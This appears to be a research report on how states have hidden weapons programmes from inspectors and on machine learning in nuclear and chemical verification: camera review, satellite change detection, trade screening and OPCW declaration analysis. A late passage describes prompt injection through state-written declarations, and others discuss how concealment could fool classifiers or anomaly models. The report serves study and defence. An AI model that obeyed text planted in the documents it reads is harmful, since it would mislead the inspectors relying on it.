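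In July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the agency about an undeclared site. Inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the material, according to Grossi, quoted in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. The agency also listed a plant where Syria had made the fuel. Excavation at the bombed site exposed cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs. The agency then declared its questions about Syria's past nuclear activities resolved, but in *Syria* (2026), Farrey's statement to the agency's board, Britain asked for further updates on where the material came from.

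Iran relied more on renovating and clearing sites. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors then became interested in the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. Iran said that it had made centrifuge parts there but had never used nuclear material. It did not let inspectors take samples until August 2003, after it had altered the building considerably. The samples still contained enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran's stock of uranium gas was also 1.9 kilograms short, which Iran blamed on leaking valves. In October 2003 it admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop in 1999 and 2002.

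The particles proved that Iran's account was false, but it was easy to read too much into them. Some were highly enriched, which suggested at first that Iran might have made material close to weapons grade. The IAEA later found that most of these had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

Removal worked much better at Lavizan-Shian, another Tehran site. Commercial satellite images published in 2004 showed that Iran had torn down the buildings and scraped away the soil since the previous summer. Inspectors took samples that June and found no nuclear material, but they warned that a clean result meant little after such a clearance. Questions about the site returned after Israel seized a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018. In May 2025, about 21 years after the clearance, the IAEA concluded that the site had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme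 that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the programme's work had used undeclared nuclear material.

### Stations that went silent

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site near the White Sea killed several nuclear workers and released radioactivity. The test-ban treaty did not cover the explosion because it was an accident and not a nuclear test, but the treaty's monitoring network had seven stations in Russia that collect radioactive particles from the air. The two nearest, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August. This was just before any particles were likely to have reached them, according to a simulation by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo (Moscow Times, 2019).

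According to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times, the simulated plume reached Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August and Zalesovo, in southern Siberia, on 13 August, when Zalesovo also stopped sending data. Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, stopped the same day, although it lay outside the map of the simulated plume. By then only two of the seven stations were sending data, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). Two more had resumed by 20 August.

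Russian officials first cited "communication and network issues". Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov then said that sending the data was voluntary and that weapons development was not the CTBTO's concern. The Kremlin's spokesman said he had no precise information on whether or how the stations transmitted data (Balmforth, 2019, *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline*).

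Five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other, according to a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress in *Guest Post* (Pollack, 2019). As a rough example, if each of seven stations independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given week, five or more would fail together in about one week in 166,000. However, these odds apply only to separate faults. One broken network link could in principle silence several stations at once, which is roughly what Russia said had happened.

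The order in which the stations failed makes that harder to believe. Michael Schöppner, a Vienna scientist who works closely with the CTBTO, said in DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that the silent stations were the ones in the path of air from the accident, and that this could indicate a deliberate shutdown. Bilibino fits this pattern less well than the other stations. No public evidence shows whether anyone switched the stations off.

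If Russia wanted to hide the nature of the accident, it did not succeed for long. American researchers used satellite images and ship-tracking data to show that a vessel that carries nuclear cargo had been at the site, and concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Later in August, Russia's weather service published a list of radioactive isotopes found in a nearby city. The isotopes showed that nuclear fission had occurred, and a running log kept at the University of Vienna (2019) describes them as a sign of a reactor accident. But the list revealed little about the engine's design, and data from the silent stations might have revealed more. Russia has since completed its part of the monitoring network, which has 32 stations, according to the Arms Control Association.

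### What exposed the deceptions

The table has separate entries for Iraq's two programmes, Iran's two sites, and Syria's reactor and fuel. Times run from the start of the hidden activity or false statement unless the table gives another starting point.

| Case | Kinds of deception | Evidence it misled | What exposed it | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | False declaration, removal, delay | Official statements, expert visits | Two defectors | 14 years from the treaty's start to the first defector |
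| Iraqi nuclear programme | False declaration, removal, delay | Inspections of declared sites | A defector, and searches after a lost war | About 9 years |
| Iraqi biological weapons | False declaration, delay | Declarations to the UN | Suppliers' records, then a defector | 4 years from the first UN declaration |
| North Korean plutonium | False declaration, disguise, delay | Nuclear material accounts | Chemical analysis of samples | Months |
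| Indian test preparations | Disguise | Satellite images | The tests themselves | Never exposed in advance |
| Kalaye Electric, Iran | False declaration, removal, delay | Statements to inspectors | An opposition group's tip, then particles | About 4 years from the first uranium test |
| Lavizan-Shian, Iran | Removal | Samples | Images of the clearance, later a wider inquiry | About 21 years from the clearance |
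| Syrian reactor | Disguise, removal, false declaration, delay | Satellite images | Ground photographs, then particles and cross-checks | About 6 years for the US, 10 for the IAEA |
| Syrian reactor fuel | False declaration, disguise | Inspections and, as far as is public, intelligence | A new government | 19 years after the air strike |
| Syrian chemical weapons | False declaration, delay | Declarations to the OPCW | Inconsistencies, then a new government | 1 year to the first doubts, 13 to the weapons |
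| Russian stations | Withheld data, if deliberate | Airborne particle data | The gap in the data | About a week |

Some specialists say that physical traces, defectors and cross-checks have exposed more than satellite images have. These cases support that view, with some qualifications. Images alone did not reveal what a state was hiding in any of them. The nearest exception is Lavizan-Shian, where images showed that the site had been cleared but not what had happened there before. Defectors or other insiders were important in the Soviet and Iraqi cases, and samples were important in North Korea, at Kalaye and at Al Kibar. Comparing different records exposed Iraq's growth medium and Syria's water pipes.

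This is likely because the states knew about the satellites and planned for them, but had much less control over microscopic particles, suppliers' records or the loyalty of their own scientists. Satellite images also show little about what a building is for. They revealed the building at Al Kibar about a year before the ground photographs arrived, but nobody could say with confidence what was inside.

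But images did more than a simple count suggests. They gave the IAEA a reason to ask for a special inspection in North Korea, confirmed where the Al Kibar photographs were taken, and helped outsiders identify the weapon at the White Sea within days. In 1995 they also revealed India's test preparations early enough for diplomacy to stop the test, a clear success that is missing from the table because there was no completed deception to record. Satellites have also improved greatly since most of these cases, so a comparison based on the 1980s and 1990s probably underrates them.

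The other kinds of evidence also have limits. Inspectors can analyse a swab only if a state lets them in or fails to clean up, and they cannot arrange for a scientist to defect. Three of the longest concealments, those of the Soviet weapons, Syria's chemical weapons and Syria's reactor fuel, ended fully only after the government responsible had fallen, which inspectors cannot plan on.

Inspectors also often detected a lie long before they could resolve the case. The IAEA needed only months to see that North Korea's figures were wrong, and the OPCW doubted Syria's chemical declaration within a year. But inspectors could not get to the hidden material in Syria for more than a decade, and they still cannot in North Korea.

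### The deceptions nobody knows about

All of these cases share an obvious bias, which is that somebody found out. If a state has hidden a programme successfully to this day, it is missing from the table, and so is the method it used. The list therefore cannot show how often deception fails. If outsiders eventually expose a share p of all serious deceptions and have exposed k so far, the expected total is about

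N = k/p

Eight known cases would mean about nine deceptions in total if outsiders expose 90 per cent of them, 16 if they expose half, and 40 if they expose a fifth. The known cases fit all three totals equally well, because the share exposed depends on how many cases remain unknown. Recent deceptions are especially likely to be missing from the count, since several of the known ones took more than ten years to emerge.

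The public record of Syria's nuclear activities changed greatly within a year. In 2025 it included a destroyed reactor and some suspicious particles, but not the 55 tonnes of fuel rods behind a wall, which Syria had made around two decades earlier. Without a change of government, the rods might have stayed there.

The same problem affects Baker's more encouraging finding that the strongest versions of nuclear verification have had no known major failure. Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, and inspectors or governments detected all of them. This record is some evidence that the systems work or deter cheating, but it would look the same if a state had cheated without being detected.

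Secrecy also distorts the comparison between detection methods. Defectors write books and inspectorates publish sample results, but intelligence agencies rarely explain what a satellite or an intercepted call contributed. The American officials who described Al Kibar refused to discuss their sources. Imagery and intercepts may therefore have contributed more to detection than the public record shows.

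### People, procedures and machine learning

These deceptions exploited people and the rules they followed. Iraq benefited from a system that sent inspectors to the places Iraq had declared, and Syria disguised a building from analysts who knew what reactors look like from above. India exploited American analysts' expectations of a new government. In most of these cases, the inspectors and analysts were not using machine learning.

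No public case shows a state deceiving a treaty monitor's machine learning, although states and others have falsified ship positions and trade documents, and researchers have fabricated satellite images. The absence of public cases is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, because monitors began to rely on them fairly recently. Allison and Herzog mention the test-ban network, the IAEA and national intelligence agencies among those that use or are introducing them. A state that had deceived one of these systems would also keep quiet, and the monitor might never notice or might prefer not to announce it.

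Some of the old methods would probably work on a model too. Syria's false roof hid the outline that linked the building to Yongbyon, and a classifier trained on pictures of known reactors might have failed to identify it, as the analysts did. Nobody has published a test of this. If monitoring stations go silent, as the Russian ones did, a model that scores only the measurements it receives has nothing to flag, so its operators have to decide beforehand to treat a gap in the data as an anomaly.

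## Machine learning in satellite imagery and inspection cameras

Inspectorates use machine learning mainly to review camera footage from plants that states have already declared. They use it more cautiously on satellite images, as a first pass before an analyst examines them. Finding secret plants automatically is still a research goal.

| Task | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Picking out relevant events in camera footage | In use, and spreading to more plants in the EU |
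| Searching footage by typing a description | Trial at a training exercise |
| Helping inspectors check seals on site | Prototype |
| Mapping buildings and noticing changes from space | Some use as an aid to analysts |
| Reading thermal and radar images | Research; the IAEA is seeking outside support |
| Finding undeclared plants without a prior lead | Research |

### How much material there is

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to figures Xinhua reported from the opening of the agency's safeguards symposium in November 2026. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or instrument.

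The number of field verifications has stayed roughly level. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports just over 3,000 that year, at more than 1,300 locations. Purchases of satellite images have grown much faster. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, gives 556 images for 2017 and 1,768 for 2023. The 2025 total of more than 2,800 is about five times the 2017 figure.

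The case for automation is much stronger for cameras than for satellite images. A team of analysts can review 2,800 satellite images a year, which is only about eight a day. If each of the nearly 1,400 cameras took one picture every ten minutes (an assumed rate), they would produce about 200,000 pictures a day. At some plants, inspectors spend several working days on average reviewing one month of footage, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*.

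Searching whole countries for undeclared plants would be an even larger task. Commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day in high resolution, and one analyst can review about 100 a day, according to *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. At that rate, reviewing a million square kilometres in a day would take 10,000 analysts.

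### Sorting camera footage

Safeguards cameras cover places that nuclear material has to pass, such as the ponds where operators store spent fuel under water. Inspectors compare each movement they find with what the operator declared. *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection*, by Cui, Gastelum and colleagues, aims to improve on older review software that relied on scene changes. Such software can detect a moving cask, the heavy container that holds spent fuel, but a passing worker or a flickering lamp can also trigger it.

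The IAEA has since built a system that recognises the casks themselves. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, trained it on transfers from ponds to dry storage at plants with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, where footage is especially laborious to review. Cameras send pictures to the agency, servers run the model on them automatically, and the review software marks the detected events and drafts a report for the inspector. In tests, the models were far more accurate than the usual motion detection. However, motion detection is easy to beat, and good results on routine transfers don't show how the models would handle a transfer that somebody wanted to hide.

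Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, is rolling out a tool that its inspectors train to pick out relevant surveillance pictures. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026) that ready-made models do not recognise the relevant objects, which also differ from plant to plant. The tool therefore trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. In each model, a large vision network already trained on other images extracts features from the pictures, and a small classifier learns to use those features to separate relevant pictures from irrelevant ones. To save labelling time, the software shows inspectors the pictures it would learn most from and applies their labels to similar ones.

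At one installation or set of cameras, the tool cut the events for manual review from 700 to 11 in a six-month period. *The JRC explains* (2026), from the Joint Research Centre, the EU laboratory that developed the tool, adds that it still finds everything that matters. That claim is much harder to check than the saving. Even if all 11 events were relevant and the tool missed none, a tool that misses 24 per cent of relevant events would get the same result about one time in 20. To be 95 per cent confident that the tool misses fewer than 1 per cent, inspectors would need about 300 relevant events without a miss. They may well have that many across all their cameras, but each camera has its own model, so a good record at one plant is only partial evidence about another.

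*AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024) describes a video algorithm from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that learns only from normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. Sandia has passed the algorithm to the IAEA. The developers did not need to know in advance what a violation would look like, which helps greatly when hardly any footage of violations exists. But unusual events are often innocent, such as an emergency repair, and the algorithm could miss a violation that looks routine.

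Replacing spent fuel with dummies, one of the oldest concealment methods, shows how an anomaly detector differs from a cask detector. If the operator removes the real fuel in an ordinary cask on an ordinary day, an anomaly detector may not flag the transfer. A cask detector would, because it flags every transfer, and the inspector could then see that the operator had not declared it. If the operator had declared the transfer but lied about its contents, the images would look right to the inspector too, and only measuring the fuel would reveal the deception.

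Newer general-purpose models may remove the need to train a classifier for each object. In *FatCat*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried models that handle both images and text, so a reviewer can type what to look for. They took their toolkit to a training exercise, processed the images overnight and showed participants the results on the last day. The participants liked the text prompts, which suggests the prompts are convenient but is little evidence of accuracy.

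Sandia's Inspecta is a digital assistant for inspectors in the field. The prototype can read printed text, recognise and produce speech, and look up information. Sandia has demonstrated it on several tasks, mainly checking seals. An error in reading a seal is easier to catch than one in reviewing months of footage, because the inspector is at the seal and can reread its number.

### Finding buildings and changes from space

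*Leveraging Computer Vision for Imagery Analytics*, a contribution to an earlier IAEA symposium, lists land classification, change detection and object identification as the three main tasks in analyzing satellite images. Change detection is the closest to everyday safeguards work. As Parada and colleagues describe it, software compares each pixel or object in one image with its counterpart in a later image and measures the difference. Analysts can then check whether a new building appears in the state's declaration.

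Comparing satellite images pixel by pixel also picks up changes in shadows, snow and crops. Larson and Laffite (2022), in *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery*, presented an IAEA system that labels the parts of an image as building, road, water and so on. The software can then compare maps of buildings, which change less with the weather. Most existing building detectors focused on cities, but the buildings at nuclear sites vary much more in size and type. Larson and Laffite trained their system on public datasets of medium-resolution images, which satellites retake often, and intended it for preliminary screening. *Nuclear Verification from Space* (2022) also used frequent images, from the European Sentinel-2 satellites.

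Han, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, trained a model on images of well-known nuclear complexes and a public data set, and tested it on images of nuclear sites from various sources. The model extracted most of the structures of interest, with some false positives. The researchers scored the model both by pixel and by object. The object score matters more for verification, because a model can label 99 per cent of the pixels correctly and still miss a small building. Finding most structures saves an analyst much of the work of outlining them, but it is not enough to show that nothing new has been built.

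A map of buildings also doesn't show what they are for, which was the difficulty at Al Kibar. Programs have long been able to detect simple objects such as ships, aircraft and railcars, but in 2024 Stanford HAI knew of no automatic way to tell whether a site was making weapons, because the visible signs are subtle, differ from site to site, and are often deliberately obscured. Allison and Herzog reached much the same conclusion in December 2025 and named deliberate concealment as the main difficulty.

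The IAEA is still working out how to measure the performance of such tools. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises a workshop the agency held with 30 outside experts in January 2025, recommends that it develop its own benchmarks for satellite image analysis under safeguards conditions. Without them, when a tool finds nothing, an analyst has no reliable estimate of how often it would have detected something that was there. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announced an initiative called SGAi to find uses for AI and put it into service, and listed better change detection among the capabilities for which the agency needs outside help. The agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions from member states.

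### Thermal and radar images

An ordinary satellite image shows the outside of a reactor building, while a thermal image may indicate whether the reactor is running. Stanford researchers began to study this in 2023, when the British company Satellite Vu launched HotSat-1, the first commercial satellite with high-resolution thermal imaging. Analysts and students compared its images with ordinary ones and other public information, and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operating. They made this judgement themselves, and the project was meant to prepare the data and methods for later automation. One reactor at a closely watched site isn't enough to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

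Analysts at CSIS, a Washington research centre, use Landsat thermal images to study North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex. They acknowledge that these images are much less sharp than ordinary high-resolution images and that clouds often spoil them. Heat also does not show which process is under way, so they cannot use it to tell a reactor in maintenance from one that is making plutonium for weapons. They also warned that a site could reduce the heat visible from space.

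North Korea may have hidden the heat of a running reactor from thermal imagery. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports that since workers finished renovating the outside of a reactor building there in summer 2025, its surface has shown no sign of heat, and in some readings it has been colder than the nearby river. Cooling water flowing into the river confirms that the reactor is running, because a running reactor has to release its heat somewhere. Daily NK considers insulation in the walls and roof the most likely explanation and thinks it may be deliberate, though insulation alone does not prove an intention to deceive. A model that used only the building's temperature would have classified the reactor as idle.

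Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The IAEA lists processing radar and thermal data among 17 top priorities for outside support, which suggests that neither is yet a fully developed part of its routine work.

### The shortage of examples

According to Parada and colleagues, developers have few examples of violations because governments treat many relevant images as sensitive, there are few historical cases, and a state could take many different routes to a weapon. Experts also have to label the images by hand, which is slow.

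Even ordinary nuclear plants provide few images by the standards of machine learning. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) collected pictures of nuclear power plants around the world and, after removing the blurred and poor ones, had 202 images of 185 plants. Secret enrichment plants and reactors provide even fewer, because only a handful have ever been discovered and they are not large, public and fairly alike, as power plants are.

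The researchers used their 202 images to adapt existing image generators to produce artificial views of such plants. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes images made for a tabletop verification exercise. The site in the exercise was invented, so no real pictures of it could exist. Synthetic images can show a plant in another season, from another angle or with a different layout, but they cannot show how a state will disguise its next plant. A model trained on them may also learn quirks of the generator that real images lack. The IAEA workshop recommended trying synthetic data while testing how well it works on real cases.

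Sandia has some relevant evidence from a related problem, accounting for nuclear material in large plants. Shoman reports that models trained on examples of anomalies often do better there than models trained only on normal data, but in many cases they do badly on kinds of anomaly that were not in their training data. Preliminary work suggests that training on randomly varied artificial anomalies, kept within realistic limits, can reduce this weakness. The results still need validation, and they concern sensor readings, which are much simpler to imitate than a landscape.

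Image generators can also produce forgeries. Parada and colleagues warn that a state might use them to hide its own activities or incriminate another country. Images can also be falsified without AI. They cite a Swedish agency that covered a government headquarters with trees and fields in published aerial photographs. The IAEA checks third-party material before relying on it, but this is harder when it has fewer genuine images of that type of site.

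### After the model has sorted the evidence

The IAEA workshop summary says that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, and it leaves final decisions to people. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that "AI still needs a human to make sure it is right," according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*.

When a model flags a camera event, an inspector opens the pictures and compares them with the operator's declaration. Most flagged events will be declared movements, and dismissing a false alarm takes a few minutes. A flagged change in a satellite image takes longer to resolve. The analyst may need a sharper or more recent image, and the agency may then have to question the state.

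Even when satellite images clearly show activity at a site, inspectors may be unable to find out what it is for. On 6 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, which the agency associates with uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, and inspectors had little prospect of going to look because Iran had just declared normal safeguards untenable.

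Human review offers much less protection when the model passes something it should have flagged. Inspectors who view only the flagged events can guard against such misses by also checking a random sample of the rest. In the Euratom example, the tool passed 689 of 700 events. If ten of those should have been flagged, the sampling formula that the IAEA uses for nuclear material shows that inspectors would have to check 47 for an even chance of finding at least one. If the model had missed only one, they would have to check 345, which would eliminate half of the time saved. Small random checks are therefore a good way to discover that a model has become unreliable, perhaps because a plant has introduced a new type of cask, but they are unlikely to catch a state that needs to deceive the model only once.

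Inside a declared plant, a movement that the cameras miss may still leave a broken seal or a shortage in the material accounts. An undeclared site has no seals or accounts, so it matters more if a model misses something in a satellite image. But analysts can keep images and footage and re-examine them when new information arrives, as the Americans did with older pictures of Al Kibar. They can also run a better model over the whole archive, so a deception that works on this year's model may fail on a later one.

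## Machine learning in trade, shipping and chemical monitoring

A secret weapons plant has no seals or material accounts for inspectors to check, but its builders usually have to buy equipment and materials, often from abroad. A purchase can leave a customs entry, an invoice, a bank transfer and a record of the ship's route. Such records helped expose Iraq's biological weapons and Syria's reactor.

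The inspected state often writes its own trade records and declarations, so it can enter a false weight, buyer or purpose. A model that reads the entry correctly will still reach the wrong conclusion. The state needs no adversarial example and need not even know that a model is in use. To mislead a satellite image classifier, by contrast, it has to change the scene below the satellite or tamper with the image. Data authentication is little help with false declarations, because it cannot show that a declaration is true. The best protection is a second source that the state does not control, such as the supplier's records or a sensor.

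### Customs codes and company networks

Traders describe their goods to customs with codes from the Harmonised System, an international list of more than 5,000 product groups. Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, of the EU's Joint Research Centre, explain that national customs authorities collect these entries and each state decides whether to publish them. The published figures cover world trade in all commodities over several years. An analyst can search them for a country that imports the kind of equipment an enrichment plant needs but has declared no such plant.

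Customs codes exist mainly for tariffs and statistics, so they are a poor guide to weapons programmes. One code can cover both a vacuum pump for a food factory and one for an enrichment plant. *Machine Learning For Detecting Nuclear-related Strategic Trade* (Nelson, 2021) lists three obstacles: the volume of nuclear-related trade is small, customs codes match export control lists poorly, and many of the goods also have civilian uses. Governments use tables to match customs codes to control lists, but according to *WCO News*, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, these tables are too inexact to rely on.

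WCO News suggests using machine learning for outlier detection, which flags unusual transactions. Nelson introduces a classifier that learns from labelled transactions, as well as language software that helps match transactions with controlled goods.

As with satellite images, most flags are false when violations are rare. Suppose 50 out of 5 million shipments belong to a secret programme, and a model detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 45 of the 50, along with about 5,000 innocent shipments.

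Grouping the flags by company helps a great deal. Suppose the 5 million shipments come from 50,000 companies with about 100 each, and the 50 illicit ones come from five companies with ten each. If analysts follow up only companies with at least three flagged shipments, they will almost certainly find all five, along with only about eight innocent companies. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which is optimistic, since an innocent company that trades in unusual goods may set off the model repeatedly. A programme can also weaken the method by dividing its purchases among several front companies. Analysts therefore look for links between companies, such as a shared address or director.

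The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a Washington research group, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, tried this kind of analysis in a two-year pilot project that applied machine learning to commercially available trade data. C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021) describes how traffickers use front companies and hide their trade in routine shipment lists. The project found that simple models saved analysts a lot of time, while complex ones helped them discover new cases. According to NTI's *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds*, analysts picked out previously unknown companies from millions of transactions.

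Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* reports that the researchers found ten companies and other entities that the US Department of Commerce then added to its trade restriction list. Six came from a 2019 exercise on Pakistan's nuclear procurement, which started from 55 entities that the American and Japanese governments had already identified. The ten additions are good evidence that the approach can find real cases, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many companies the analysts missed. A search that starts from known buyers is likely to miss a network with no links to them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who was not involved, told Physics Today that the report identified "certain limited cases" in which machine learning was useful.

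National agencies seem to have gone further than inspectorates in using machine learning. Allison and Herzog report that intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software on trade flows, financial logs and shipping data to find illicit procurement, but such agencies rarely publish error rates. The IAEA set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade in 2004, after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Under the Additional Protocol, states report their exports of specified nuclear equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them. The IAEA has not made public how much of this work it now does with machine learning. Allison and Herzog warn that promising algorithms can sit unused at verification agencies for years because of slow validation, bureaucratic inertia, and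 worries about sovereignty and commercial secrecy.

### Chemical declarations that do not match

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with very few peaceful uses, such as nerve and blister agents. Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and weapons ingredients that industry uses on a modest scale, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities. States declare what they produce and trade. The OPCW compares exporters' and importers' accounts every year and inspects a sample of the plants.

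The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows how Britain prepares its declarations. Officials collect information from about 350 companies, universities and other organisations, then send the combined data to The Hague within 90 days of the end of the year. Other governments do the same, though some use export permits instead of company reports. The OPCW then compares what each pair of trading partners declared for each chemical.

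The OPCW counted 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states in 2023, of which 807 were above the quantity at which states must declare them. For 567 of these 807 (70 per cent), involving 89 states, the declarations did not match. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) gives annual discrepancy rates of between 66 and 74 per cent for 2017 to 2022.

The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) defines a discrepancy as a transfer that only one of the two states declares, or for which their declared figures differ by more than the declaration threshold. For a Schedule 3 chemical, that threshold is 30 tonnes a year. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists many innocent causes, with worked examples.

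| Innocent cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Number formats | "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others |
| Wrong chemical | The exporter enters 20 tonnes under the wrong name, which widens a 15-tonne gap to 35 tonnes |
| Shipment at the end of the year | The goods leave in December and arrive in January, so the figures disagree in both years |
| Different rules for mixtures | One state counts weaker mixtures than the other and declares 25.8 tonnes against 21 |
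| Threshold applied to each company | The exporting state leaves out small traders and declares 1.2 tonnes against 2.6 |
| Transit | The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through |

National officials gave Vestergaard and colleagues further reasons. Companies overlook a listed chemical in a mixture, or do not report sales within a customs union because no customs officer is involved. A state that relies on permits may declare a shipment that the seller later cancelled.

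Declarations of Schedule 1 transfers match much better. States declared 29 of these transfers for 2023, and both partners had notified and declared 28 of them. Errors are less likely because the transfers are few and small, and states must announce them in advance. This suggests that the high discrepancy rate for the other chemicals comes more from how states collect and report the data than from widespread cheating.

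Inspectors also find many ordinary mistakes. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections, enough to cover about 4 per cent of the 5,072 plants subject to inspection. In 108 cases the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Errors in declarations led to three other visits to plants that were not subject to inspection.

### What a mismatch is worth as evidence

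Even if every diversion of a chemical produced a discrepancy, so would about 70 per cent of honest transfers, assuming that nearly all present discrepancies are innocent. A discrepancy would then multiply the odds of a diversion by only about 1.4 (1/0.70). If better record-keeping reduced the share of honest transfers with discrepancies to 7 per cent, a discrepancy would multiply the odds by about 14. Correcting decimal points and dates may therefore improve detection more than using a better anomaly detector on the present data.

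Because innocent errors are so common, a dishonest state can also blame a false figure on a typing mistake, which is hard to disprove. The OPCW's reply form has an option for states that have checked their figures and found no error or explanation. Resolving a case can take several months to more than a year, and Vestergaard and colleagues found that some governments never reply to their counterparts.

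Matching records do not prove honesty either. If a front company gives its supplier a false purpose for an order, the exporter and the importer will still record the right chemical in the right quantity. Their records will also match if the buyer diverts the chemical after it arrives, or if the two governments are cheating together. Comparing records also cannot reveal chemicals that a state makes secretly for itself, which was the more serious problem with Syria's declaration.

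Vestergaard and colleagues tested a shared digital ledger in which the seller and the buyer both record each sale and the software immediately flags any difference. Companies could then correct a mistake before it reached the national totals. The trial covered 49 real chemicals but used invented countries and companies, so it showed that the software can work but did not test whether real companies would use it carefully. This kind of ledger also keeps the original entry when someone adds a correction, which makes later tampering easier to detect. But if the seller and the buyer agree on a false entry, their records match and the software does not flag it.

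### Artificial intelligence at the OPCW

The OPCW has more than 25 years of declarations, but a computer can't easily search them. According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of scientific advisers, about 90 states submit these declarations in six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Staff must type in the data from these, which introduces errors. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, and many older ones exist only on paper or as poor scans. The advisers conclude that the OPCW lacks the structured data it would need to look for inconsistencies and trends.

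For verification, the advisers mainly propose a system that would digitise and translate the declarations, extract the figures and store them in a searchable database, with experts checking the results. The system could then help staff find transfers that do not match. The advisers want the OPCW to begin with a small pilot and set error rates that would trigger a review. They also recommend studying where else AI could help, for instance in finding anomalies in declarations or analysing public data.

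Much of the proposal follows the IAEA, whose safeguards department has begun to develop similar tools, some based on large language models. The IAEA runs its systems on computers with no connection to outside networks. It also preserves each document exactly as the state submitted it, including mistakes and ambiguities. This helps it detect deception, because software that corrected an odd figure without flagging it could remove the only sign that something was wrong.

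Language models also bring a new technical risk, prompt injection, in which someone puts text into a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. A state writes its own declaration, so it would control part of what the model reads. The advisers warn of this risk and recommend checking and cleaning inputs and monitoring the system continuously. But a state that only wants to hide a shipment can do so much more simply by leaving it out of the declaration.

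New software also takes time to deliver. The OPCW estimated that its modernised system for industry declarations was 40 per cent complete at the end of 2024, with delivery planned for the end of 2026. It had paused work on a separate analytics program after completing about 60 per cent of it, because other projects took priority.

### False ship positions and disguised cargo

Falsified shipping records are among the best-documented examples of deception through machine-readable data. Most large ships must carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed. Governments introduced AIS mainly to prevent collisions. It was not designed to withstand dishonest users, and a crew can switch off the transponder or enter false details.

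The UN Panel of Experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea reported several such cases. In 2017 it described the *Jie Shun*, a cargo ship that had sailed from North Korea with its transponder off for most of the voyage. Egypt stopped the ship in August 2016 and found about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under some 2,300 tonnes of iron ore. The shipping papers described the crates as containing parts for underwater pumps. A model that screened those papers could have processed them correctly and still missed the weapons.

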